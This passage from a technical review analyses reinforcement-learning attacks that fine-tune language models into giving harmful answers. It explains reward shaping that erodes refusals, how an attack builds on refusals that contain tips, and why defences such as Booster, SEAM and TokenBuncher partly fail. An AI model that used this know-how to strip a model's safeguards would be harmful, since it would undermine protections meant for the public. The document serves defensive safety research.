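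The same formula covers harmless training and attacks, which differ only in the reward. If the reward is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. In an RL attack, the reward is higher for unsafe responses, so the covariance is negative and safety falls. For example, if a model complies 8% of the time and the reward gives compliant answers 100 times the weight of refusals, compliance rises to $8/(8+0.92)$, or about 90%.

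However, the formula treats each request separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A mathematics reward does not favor any change in the answer to a request for malware, but updates made for mathematics could still change that answer as a side effect. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

The average makes the experimental results look more reassuring than they are. The entire decrease comes from two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that already answered about 60% of the unsafe requests harmfully. Their rates of harmful answers fell by about 9 and 20 points. The rate rose by roughly 1 to 4 points in the other four models, so RL on harmless tasks preserved most of their refusals but not all.

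The comparison with supervised training is also uneven. All three retrained models below started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The harmful shares combine results from the five sets of unsafe requests. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Harmful answers | Correct on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 13% |
| After RL on mathematics | 14% | 17% |
| OpenThinker (supervised) | 25% | 60% |
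| s1.1 (supervised) | 44% | 53% |

The supervised models learned from different data and became far better at mathematics, while the RL model barely improved and so had little opportunity to lose its refusals. Cho and colleagues therefore show that harmless RL can leave safety mostly intact, but not that it would do so after a gain in ability as large as the supervised models'. Their introduction also cites reports that safety eroded during reasoning training, including Cisco's security evaluation of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

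Liu and colleagues tested the reward's role more directly. They trained the DeepSeek reasoning model with the same algorithm and the same 64 harmful requests as in their attack, but reversed the reward so that refusals scored highest. The share of fully harmful answers fell from 29% to 0.4%, whereas the original reward had raised it to about 96%.

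## Do defences built against supervised attacks hold, and can the damage be repaired?

Researchers developed many defences against harmful fine-tuning before they paid much attention to RL attacks. Feng et al. and Liu et al. tested six of these defences. Some made the attacked models less harmful, but none kept a model nearly as safe as it was before the attack. Liu et al. also tried to repair an attacked model and failed, possibly because their method had little to work with.

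### How the defences work

Five of the six defences change the model before release, so a developer could use them on open-weight models. They prepare the model for a supervised attack, in which the attacker lowers the model's loss $h(\theta)$ on pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. The defender does not have the attacker's pairs but can collect similar ones and use them to estimate which way the attack would push the parameters.

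RepNoise (representation noising) tries to remove the information about harmful text that an attack would build on. A model holds this information in its representations, the internal activity its layers produce as it processes text. RepNoise trains the model until its representations of harmful text resemble random noise. It also trains the model to make harmful answers less likely and to keep harmless behaviour stable.

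Booster simulates one step of the attack. It shifts the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalises the model for the resulting drop. The defender minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\Big[h(\theta)-h\Big(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the bracket is close to zero, a step of training on harmful answers achieves little.

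T-Vaccine disturbs the model's representations while the model is learning to refuse, so that its refusals will withstand similar disturbances later. It saves memory by concentrating on the layers where harmful data produce the largest gradients, whereas an earlier method, Vaccine, disturbs every layer. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which stabilises representations, from methods such as Booster, which control how the parameters respond to harmful gradients.

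CTRAP, or collapse trap, is meant to leave an attacker with a useless model. It also simulates a step of harmful training, but then trains the shifted model to produce fixed, meaningless tokens. Moving the parameters in that direction should therefore break the model, while ordinary fine-tuning should not.

SEAM, introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026), has the same aim. It trains the model so that the gradient on harmful pairs, $g_a$, and the gradient on ordinary data, $g_b$, point in opposite directions. A supervised attack with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the loss on ordinary data by about $-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b$. This change is positive when the gradients are opposed, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful pairs in advance, so the attacker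 needs more steps and damages the model more.

SafeLoRA works after fine-tuning. It subtracts the weights of an unaligned version of the model from those of an aligned version to find the directions in which safety training moved them. It then projects the changes made by fine-tuning onto those directions:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{original}}+C\,(W_{\text{attacked}}-W_{\text{original}})$$

where $C$ is the projection for a given layer. SafeLoRA therefore suits a hosted service but not open weights.

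### Results against RL attacks

Feng and colleagues applied four of the defences to Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, and attacked each protected model with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++. The table averages their results over the three models, and the post-attack results are also averaged over the four algorithms. The unsafe shares combine HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the ratings measure how helpful the harmful answers were.

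| Defence | Unsafe answers before attack | Unsafe answers after attack | Rating after attack (0–10) | WMDP-evil after attack | MMLU-Pro before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 63% | 9.0 | 54% | 48% |
| RepNoise | 4% | 62% | 8.5 | 50% | 41% |
| SEAM | 4% | 57% | 7.5 | 43% | 36% |
| CTRAP | 1% | 55% | 7.2 | 41% | 26% |
| Booster | 0.1% | 53% | 6.7 | 30% | 33% |

All four defences made the models safer before the attack, but most of that benefit disappeared afterwards. RepNoise barely changed the number of unsafe answers. Booster did best, most clearly on Qwen2.5-7B, where 46% of StrongREJECT answers were unsafe after RLOO, compared with 70% without a defence.

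Feng and colleagues write that all the protection had gone within 50 training steps. The curves behind this claim cover only the two Qwen models and score answers given during training. But some protection remained in the final results, since Booster's models gave fewer unsafe answers and their answers were less helpful.

Booster's biggest effect was on WMDP-evil, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with malicious wording. After the attacks, Qwen2.5-3B scored 16% to 23% with Booster and about 51% without it. Part of this gap reflects general damage, since Booster had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 45% to 30% before the attacks. But CTRAP cut the MMLU-Pro score further, to 19%, and the model still scored 35% to 41% on WMDP-evil. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model with Booster must often have refused or failed to pick an option. Only refusals would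 suggest that its safety training had survived, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

Even before any attack, the defences lowered the three models' average score on grade-school maths from 81% to between 48% and 63%, depending on the defence. They also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. XSTest includes safe requests that sound dangerous. The unprotected models complied with 91% to 98% of these, and the SEAM-protected models with only 18% to 60%.

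Wang and colleagues report a much smaller loss of performance with SEAM. Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 45.8% to 45.0%. Feng and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which may not have suited their models, so careful tuning might have given better results.

Their table also has no results for supervised attacks on the same protected models, so it cannot show that the defences failed because the attacks used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues note that most existing defences also fail against supervised attacks with more data or a higher learning rate.

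Liu and colleagues compared the two attacks on Llama-3-8B. When the attacks used the 64 harmful requests from their main experiments, T-Vaccine lowered the supervised attack's success rate by 14.7 percentage points and the RL attack's by 6.7. In a second test, which mixed 100 harmful examples with 900 harmless ones, T-Vaccine lowered the supervised attack's success rate by 6.0 points, but the RL attack's rose by 0.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing in safety data made the model more harmful. However, the harmless examples were film reviews, not safety data, and a rise of 0.8 points is fewer than ten answers out of 820.

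SafeLoRA worked about equally well against both attacks. The stronger of its two versions lowered the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 4.81 to 3.12 after the supervised attack and from 4.96 to 3.33 after the RL attack. The original model scored 1.15, so SafeLoRA undid a little under half of the damage in each case. The RL-attacked model's average accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. Liu and colleagues say that existing defences weaken significantly against RL attacks, which fits their T-Vaccine results much better than their SafeLoRA results.

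### Fixed data and self-generated data

A supervised attack trains on a fixed set of answers, so a defender with similar answers can estimate its effect in advance. An RL attack follows the policy gradient, $u$, which changes during training because it depends on the policy's own answers. Much of the update also comes from making refusals less likely, which a simulation leaves out if it only raises the probability of pre-written harmful answers.

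Booster penalises a drop in the loss on particular harmful answers, but an RL attack can succeed without lowering that loss. It can begin by reinforcing a refusal that includes a few tips, as in Cao's WiFi example, and then reinforce whatever slightly more compliant answers the changed model writes next. To simulate this attack accurately, the defender would have to predict both the attacker's reward and the answers of model versions that do not exist yet.

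SEAM's trap has a similar gap. An RL step changes the loss on ordinary data by about $\eta\,u\cdot g_b$. The trap would work if the model's own harmful answers resembled those in the defender's dataset, because $u$ would then point roughly along $-g_a$. Otherwise, the opposition between $g_a$ and $g_b$ would not ensure that $u$ damaged the model. The trap may also need larger changes to the model than an RL attack makes. Wang and colleagues saw models collapse under intensive supervised attacks, whereas Liu and colleagues' RL attack changed the model much less than their supervised one.

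The results from Llama-3-8B fit this account. T-Vaccine, which prepares the model with fixed data, lost about half its effect against the RL attack, while SafeLoRA, which works on the finished weights, lost almost none. But this compares only two defences on one model, and neither group measured how much the direction of an RL attack differs from the simulated one.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) offers another explanation, which also applies to supervised attacks. A large model has so many parameters that blocking one route to harmful behaviour leaves others that training can find. Both explanations may be correct, in which case a more accurate simulation would help but would not be enough.

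### Reversing the reward

Liu and colleagues tested whether the reversed reward that taught the DeepSeek reasoning model to refuse could also repair a Llama-3-8B that they had attacked with the same 64 requests.

| Model | Fully harmful answers | Average harm (1–5) | Open-ended tasks (1–10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 29% | 2.98 | 7.22 | 74% |
| DeepSeek, after reversed reward | 0.4% | 1.13 | 6.39 | 74% |
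| Llama-3-8B, after attack | 97% | 4.96 | 7.73 | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B, after attack and reversed reward | 96% | 4.67 | 2.73 | 53% |

The DeepSeek model lost little of its usefulness, but the reversed reward badly damaged the attacked Llama model's abilities and left it almost as harmful as before. Liu and colleagues infer a fundamental asymmetry, in which 64 requests are enough to destroy safety training but not to restore it.

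At least one figure in the last row must be wrong. If 96% of the answers had the top harm score of 5, the average could not be below 4.8, even if all the others scored 1. With an average of 4.67, at most 92% of answers could be fully harmful. The model was very harmful in either case, but the error is a reason not to rely on the details.

A simpler explanation for the failure is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, and a model that always complies produces no refusals to reward. The attacked Llama model rarely refused. About 3% of its answers scored below 5, and its average was 4.96, so most of the lower-scoring answers must have scored 4. Allowing for rounding, fewer than one answer in 200 can have been a refusal. Refusals were probably even rarer on the 64 training requests, since the attack had trained the model to comply with them.

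The original attack was easier to start because the unattacked Llama model already gave fully harmful answers to 1.8% of requests. The DeepSeek model gave many harmful answers and many safe ones. The experiment therefore compares one model that had safe answers to reinforce and another that had almost none, so it can't show whether damage from an RL attack is unusually hard to undo.

The differences that remained between the Llama model's answers may also have trained it to give somewhat worse harmful answers rather than to refuse. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within a group, so if three answers fully comply and the fourth is slightly less complete, it strongly reinforces the fourth.

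A lack of contrast between rewards cannot fully explain why the model lost abilities. If the rewards within each group had been identical, they would not have changed the model, and its abilities would have survived. Something else must have changed the parameters, and recent work on safety training suggests a possible cause.

### When safety training runs out of contrast

When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models for safety, many groups of answers were entirely unsafe. They also found that unsafe answers to difficult requests persisted and became more varied in meaning as training continued. They call this unsafe diversification and attribute it to the entropy bonus, a term that many developers add to the training objective to encourage variety.

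When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still affect the policy. Let $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ be their weights. If every response within reach is unsafe, Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy under these two terms is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

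Suppose the reference model gives two unsafe answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the weights are equal, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The square roots of the probabilities are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which makes the policy more varied but no safer.

This result may help explain the damage to the Llama model. Liu and colleagues' attack used a small entropy bonus and no KL penalty, and they do not list different settings for the repair. If the settings were the same, $\alpha$ was zero, and training on groups without contrast only pushed the model towards making all responses equally likely. Enough of this training would ruin a model's answers to ordinary requests. But it should also have ruined its harmful answers, and the reported 96% contradicts that. The formula also describes only where training would end up, not how quickly it would get there.

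Chen and colleagues' remedy combines the written safe answers with several other measures. They discard the answers that contrast least with the others in their group. To prevent needless refusals, they reward useful answers to harmless requests and apply an extra KL penalty to those requests only.

On Qwen3-8B, the average safety error, which combines harmful answers and needless refusals, started at 19.6%. GRPO alone lowered it to 15.5%, supervised training combined with GRPO to 12.5%, and the full method to 1.9%.

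The written answers accounted for only part of the improvement. The filter alone reduced the error to 5.2%, and adding the written answers reduced it to 2.4%. Without the written answers, the rest of the method reached 4.7%. A filter cannot add a safe answer to a group that has none, so entirely unsafe groups may not have been GRPO's main problem here.

### Supervised repair

Supervised training on refusals is the obvious way to repair a model that never refuses, because it does not depend on the model's own answers. Its effect is strongest when refusals are rarest, which is when GRPO has the fewest refusals to learn from. Suppose a model can only comply or refuse, and refuses with probability $q$. Training on a written refusal pushes up the log-odds of refusing with a strength of $1-q$. At $q=0.01$ this is 0.99, whereas the average push from GRPO with groups of four is about 0.02.

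Liu and colleagues do not report trying this on the attacked Llama model, so their result shows only that one form of reinforcement learning failed to repair one model.

Supervised repair has worked well after other kinds of fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single carefully chosen safety example restored models' safety after supervised attacks, even large ones, without reducing their performance on ordinary tasks. According to the paper, this works because the safety example's gradient points almost directly against the harmful gradients. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 50 safety examples repaired models whose refusals had weakened during fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Even without retraining, a fixed prefix cut a Llama model's attack success rate from 60% to 2% in one test and from 86% to 35% in another. The prefix taught the model nothing about safety,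 so the model must have retained some of its earlier safety training.

Two other studies suggest that safety training can survive in a model that no longer behaves safely. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), removing neurons linked to reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model made it behave more safely. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a repair of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Within three steps, the pattern of its losses on harmful examples had a correlation of 0.996 with the original model's.

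Repair is sometimes harder than this. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) deliberately misaligned models with several training methods and found that retraining them restored safety only partially and often made them slightly less useful. DPO usually restored the most safety but also reduced usefulness.

None of these repairs was tried after an RL attack, and it is hard to predict how much difference that would make. An RL attack changes a model's output less than a supervised attack does, so there may be less to undo. But Liu and colleagues mapped the parameters around the attacked model and found almost no safe region left nearby.

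Fine-tuning services are the most likely users of a repair. *TRACE* (2026) points out that they could not feasibly repeat the full safety training for every customer's model, so they would need a repair as short as those that have worked after supervised attacks.

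## How can a model be trained so that a harmful reward has nothing to work on?

In an RL attack, a model learns only from differences in reward, so it learns nothing if all its responses to a harmful request score alike. The same lack of contrast can hinder developers who use GRPO for safety training, but two defences create it deliberately to block attacks. Reward Neutralization, by Cao, trains a model to refuse so briefly that the refusal contains no detail for a judge to reward. TokenBuncher, by Feng and colleagues, trains a model to give almost the same refusal every time. It also scrambles the alternatives to that refusal, so an attack that weakens the refusal produces nonsense.

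Both defences change the model, so a developer can apply them before releasing its weights. Bait, the defence that Huang and colleagues designed for fine-tuning services, instead changes the rewards while the provider trains the model.

### Why equal rewards stop learning

The general theory is older than either defence. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied why reinforcement learning sometimes fails to improve a model. For a request $x$, let $V(x)$ be the policy's average reward and $\sigma_r(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

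$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,T\,\gamma\,\sigma_r(x)^{2/3}$$

The left-hand side is the size of the gradient. On the right, $T$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, the scores the model converts into token probabilities. When rewards barely vary, the gradient is close to zero, no matter how low the average reward is.

Razin and colleagues found this problem in three of seven text-generation datasets. Small models gave uniformly poor answers to many of the inputs, and reinforcement learning improved those answers less than others. Too few samples could also have caused this, so the researchers tested classification tasks, where they could calculate the exact gradient without sampling. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn the low-variation inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly.

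*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) uses the same principle to speed up training, by selecting the mathematics questions on which a model's rewards should vary most. With this selection, five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters needed 28% to 64% fewer training steps to match ordinary GRPO on a large set of questions. A defender instead wants a model whose rewards vary as little as possible on harmful requests.

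Rewards can be equal because different responses deserve the same score, or because the responses hardly differ. Razin and colleagues thought near-identical responses would rarely cause problems, since language models are seldom so predictable. TokenBuncher deliberately makes a model that predictable, but only for harmful requests. Reward Neutralization relies more on making the responses equally useless.

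### Short, uninformative refusals

Cao's aim is a policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\text{attack}}(x,y)\big]\approx\text{a low constant}$$

for every harmful request $x$ in a given category and every reward $r_{\text{attack}}$ that an attacker might choose. To get there, Cao trains the model with GRPO before release, using a reward of the defender's own. Refusals that contain as little information as possible score highest. Explanations, technical details and elaborations lose points, even when the model ends up refusing.

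Penalising long refusals makes sense because an attack can start from one. In Cao's WiFi example, the attack first built on a refusal that included a few harmless tips, which a model that only gives flat refusals would not provide.

Cao trained on each category of harm separately, with 60 to 80 prompts per category, and tested two categories, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The defensive reward fluctuated at first and settled after about 60 to 80 steps. Cao argues that so few prompts can protect a whole category because reinforcement learning changes the model's general policy, whereas supervised training teaches fixed pairs of requests and answers. Harm scores stayed at 2 or below on new requests from the same two categories. A developer would still have to anticipate which categories need protection. As Cao describes it, the method also trains only on harmful prompts, so its reward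 doesn't discourage curt refusals of harmless ones.

The formula for Cao's aim requires only a low average reward, which is weaker than what the defence needs, because GRPO learns from differences between rewards. If one response in 1,000 scores 9 and the others score 0, the average is 0.009, which easily meets the goal, yet any group that contains the rare response will reinforce it at full strength. Cao also sees an advantage for the defender, who only has to establish a pattern of refusal, while an attacker has to discover an exploitable pattern. But the attacker may well have the advantage, because the defence must suppress every useful response to every request in the category, and an attacker needs only a few to start from.

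The requirement that the formula hold for *every* reward is also very hard to meet. One judge may find two refusals equally useless while another scores them differently because of their length or tone. Rewarding such differences would not directly teach the model to do harm, but it would change the policy. To rule out all differences in reward, the model would have to give the same response every time.

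A nearly constant response comes close. If a model's most likely response has probability $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ no more than one half, then for any reward between 0 and 1

$$\sigma_r(x)\le\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the standard deviation of the reward cannot exceed 0.01, whatever the attacker rewards. TokenBuncher aims for this kind of protection, and uses entropy to measure how close the model is to always giving the same response.

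### The entropy bound

When Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics for 1,000 steps, the entropy of its answers fell as its accuracy rose. They inferred that reinforcement learning draws on a model's entropy, and that a defender could use up this entropy on harmful requests in advance.

Other evidence gives this inference mixed support. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, reports that training changed a model almost only where it had been uncertain. On 32 mathematics problems, the more uncertain half of the token positions accounted for 99.8% of the change. But Liu and colleagues found that entropy rose after an RL attack, so such training does not always reduce it. The defence relies only on the weaker claim that a reward can do little to change a policy with low entropy.

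Feng and colleagues prove a version of that claim. If $\bar H$ is the entropy of the policy's responses, averaged over the attacker's requests, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|\le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)},\qquad C=L\,(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa)$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's objective, including any KL penalty with weight $\beta$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The constant $L$ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and $\kappa$ bounds how far the log-probability of any response has moved from its value under the reference model. The proof assumes this movement is still small.

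The proof treats each possible response to a request as a single outcome. Let $\pi$ be the list of all their probabilities, $z$ the logits behind them, and $e_y$ a list with 1 for response $y$ and 0 for every other response. For a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities,

$$\nabla_z\log\pi(y)=e_y-\pi$$

If one response has probability 1, then $\pi$ equals $e_y$ and the difference is zero, so no reward, however large, can change the policy.

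In general, the gradient with respect to the logits is the average of $A(y)\,(e_y-\pi)$, where $A(y)$ combines the reward and the KL penalty and never exceeds $A_{\max}=R_{\max}+\beta\kappa$ in size. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

$$\|\nabla_z J\|\le A_{\max}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_y-\pi\|^2}=A_{\max}\sqrt{1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2}$$

The expression under the last square root is the probability that two independent responses to the same request differ. If they almost never differ, the reward has almost nothing to compare. Entropy limits this probability, because

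$$1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2\;\le\;1-e^{-H}\;\le\;H$$

Multiplying by $L$ converts the bound on the logits into one on the parameters, and averaging over requests completes the proof.

A model that can only refuse or comply shows how much the bound shrinks. If it complies 8% of the time, its entropy is

$$-0.08\ln 0.08-0.92\ln 0.92\approx 0.279$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If it complies 0.01% of the time, its entropy is about 0.00102 nats. Entropy is then 273 times lower, and the bound, which depends on its square root, is about 16.5 times lower.

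The actual gradient can shrink by a different amount. The table compares the bound with the average push on the log-odds of complying when compliance earns a reward of 1 and refusal earns 0.

| Quantity | Compliance at 8% | Compliance at 0.01% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of entropy (the bound, without $C$) | 0.528 | 0.032 | 16.5 times |
| Push with unscaled rewards, $p(1-p)$ | 0.074 | 0.0001 | 736 times |
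| Push with GRPO's scaling, very large groups, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.27 | 0.010 | 27 times |
| Push with GRPO's scaling, groups of four | 0.12 | 0.00017 | about 720 times |

In this example, the bound understates the protection. It also describes only how the gradient scales, because Feng and colleagues do not estimate the constant $C$. This constant could be very large for a language model, in which a vast number of possible responses share the same parameters.

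### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits a single gradient, but an attack consists of many updates. Each successful update makes compliance slightly more likely, which raises the entropy and loosens the bound for the next update. The bound also never reaches zero, because that would require zero entropy, and a model that samples from a softmax always has some.

The two-outcome model gives an idea of the delay. With very large groups and GRPO's scaling, the log-odds of complying rise at a rate of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The training time needed to go from an initial compliance rate $p_0$ to 50% is then

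$$t=\int_{p_0}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{[p(1-p)]^{3/2}}=\frac{2(1-2p_0)}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

in units that depend on the learning rate. This comes to about 6 for a starting rate of 8% and about 200 for 0.01%. Cutting compliance 800-fold has therefore made the attack about 32 times longer. With small groups the delay would be much longer, since nearly every group would contain only refusals.

Razin and colleagues also describe such training as very slow but not impossible. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma_r^2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward. Lowering compliance from 8% to 0.01% multiplies $1/\sigma_r^2$ by about 736. A delay of this size could still defeat an attacker with a limited budget. Feng and colleagues aim for either that outcome or a model that loses its abilities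 as the attack progresses.

Two parts of ordinary training can partly undo the shrinkage. One is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges weak signals. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO in effect maximises something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves this for the idealised case where the group is large enough to give the exact mean and standard deviation. On the arcsine scale, raising compliance from 0.01% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 59%. Rare successes therefore get far more weight than they would if the algorithm maximised average reward.

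Without a KL penalty, the same proof still gives a bound after this rescaling, with 1 in place of $A_{\max}$, because scaled rewards have an average square of 1. But the bound limits an average over all possible groups, and individual updates can still be large. In a group of four with one compliant answer, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the model complies 8% or 0.01% of the time, although such groups are rarer at the lower rate.

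Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales gradients by dividing each parameter's update by a running estimate of its typical size. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam does this for the whole batch, so an input whose responses all earn equal rewards still contributes little compared with the others. But if a batch contains only harmful requests and all their gradients are tiny, no larger gradients outweigh them. Adam could then restore much of the update's size, although it would also enlarge random noise.

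The bound does not cover supervised attacks. The less likely the model is to produce a written answer, the larger the gradient from training on it, so making compliance rare increases that gradient. Razin and colleagues found that a supervised phase was the best way to restart stalled reinforcement learning. On one question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 after supervised training. Raising the learning rate, sampling randomness or entropy bonus did not help. A shortened supervised phase that used 1% of the examples still gave 96% of the reward of a full one. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest combining TokenBuncher with SEAM, which targets supervised attacks.

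The theorem also differs from TokenBuncher's training objective in that it uses the entropy of a whole response rather than the average per token. The total is roughly the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so an average of 0.001 nats over 300 tokens adds up to about 0.3 nats, more than in the example with 8% compliance. A model could lower its average by padding a refusal with predictable phrases, without making the whole response any more predictable. Short refusals like Cao's would help to keep the total down.

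### Minimising entropy directly

The simplest way to apply the bound is to treat entropy as a loss and train the model to reduce it. Feng and colleagues tried this first and called it direct entropy minimisation. They collected harmful requests, sampled the model's responses and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DEM}}(\theta)=\sum_{x\in D_{\text{aux}}}\bar h(x,y)$$

where $D_{\text{aux}}$ is the defender's set of requests and $\bar h(x,y)$ is the average per-token entropy along response $y$. They then attacked the protected models with GRPO. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT figures are shares of unsafe answers, and the WMDP-evil figures are shares of correct ones.

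| Model | Test | Attacked without a defence | Attacked after direct entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 45.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | StrongREJECT | 75.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WMDP-evil | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 78.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WMDP-evil | 65.3% | 56.4% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 72.5% for the unprotected 3-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT.) The defence helped a good deal on StrongREJECT but little on HarmBench, and most of the gain on WMDP-evil remained.

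Feng and colleagues traced the failure to poor generalisation. The attacker's requests were similar but not identical to the defender's, and the low entropy did not carry over to all of them. The attack could then reinforce the few responses that still earned positive rewards. This is consistent with the theorem, which depends on entropy over the attacker's requests, while the defender can measure entropy only on its own requests.

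The form of the loss may also have contributed. The average entropy of a policy's responses can fall in two ways, which appear as two terms in its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\bar h(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[\nabla_\theta\bar h(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\bar h(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term makes the model more certain of each next token in the responses it has sampled. The second moves probability away from responses with many uncertain points and towards more predictable ones. A loss that treats the sampled responses as fixed follows only the first term. If one of those responses complies, the loss makes the model more certain of each token in it, without steering the model back to a refusal.

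### Entropy as a reward

TokenBuncher follows the second term instead. It uses GRPO, with negative entropy as the reward for harmful requests:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\bar h(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmful request}\\[4pt]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmless request}\end{cases}$$

For each harmful request, the model writes four responses, and training reinforces the most predictable one. Refusals tend to be formulaic, while compliant answers can continue in more ways, so the reward should usually favour refusals without needing a judge to assess harmfulness.

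Suppose all four responses are refusals, with average entropies of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.015 nats per token. GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Because GRPO scales up these tiny differences, training continues to lower the entropy even when the model is already very predictable. A safety reward would give all four refusals the same score, so their advantages would be zero and they would provide no training signal.

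Feng and colleagues considered two other ways to improve generalisation. One was to add more varied harmful requests to the direct method, but an attacker might still use requests that the additions did not cover. The other was DPO, which needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and there is no obvious response to reject when the goal is low entropy. They expected online reinforcement learning to work better because it explores the model's own responses, including rare ones, and other researchers had found that it generalises better than supervised training. In tests after an attack, TokenBuncher's models gave far fewer unsafe answers than models trained with direct entropy minimisation.

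Exploration alone probably cannot explain that improvement. A defender has to sample a rare response before discouraging it, just as an attacker has to sample one before reinforcing it. In Feng and colleagues' set-up, the steps that use the entropy reward produce only about 14,500 responses, so a response with a probability of 0.01% would turn up once or twice. If the defence suppresses responses that rare on new requests, it must be mainly because what the model learns about common responses carries over to them.

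The reward also measures only predictability, so a model that always complied in the same words would score as well as one that always refused in the same words. In the two-outcome model, lowering the entropy makes the more common response even more common, so compliance becomes rarer only if the model starts out complying less than half the time. TokenBuncher therefore relies on earlier safety training to have made refusal the usual response. This assumption is reasonable for a well-aligned chat model but riskier for reasoning models with little safety training of their own, or for kinds of request that a model usually answers.

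The KL reward on harmless requests keeps the defence from making the model predictable on those requests too. It favours responses for which the model's token probabilities have moved least from the original model's. At the start of training the two models are identical, so this reward is zero for every response. It takes effect once training on harmful requests starts to change how the model responds to harmless ones. GRPO compares only responses to the same request, so responses scored with one reward are never compared with responses scored with the other. Feng and colleagues used 10,000 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones.

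### The Token Noiser

Low entropy slows an attack but does not affect what the model can do if the attack succeeds. Feng and colleagues examined the token probabilities of a model trained with direct entropy minimisation. The expected token of the refusal had a probability close to 1 and every other token had a probability close to 0, but the order among the unlikely tokens had hardly changed. The tokens that would begin a harmful answer still ranked near the top, and when an attack weakened the refusal, they became the most likely.

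A second part of the training, the Token Noiser, disturbs this order. At each position in a refusal, it leaves most of the probability on the expected token and spreads the small remainder randomly over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that pushes the model away from refusing should then raise the probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens together.

As a simplified example, suppose that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens opens a refusal with "Sorry" at a probability of 99%. An attack lowers only the logit of "Sorry", until its probability is 50%. Each of the other 99,999 tokens, including the main alternative, "Sure", then becomes 50 times as likely.

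| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy only, before the attack | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Low entropy only, after the attack | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| With noise, before the attack | 99% | about 0.00001% | about 1% |
| With noise, after the attack | 50% | about 0.0005% | about 50% |

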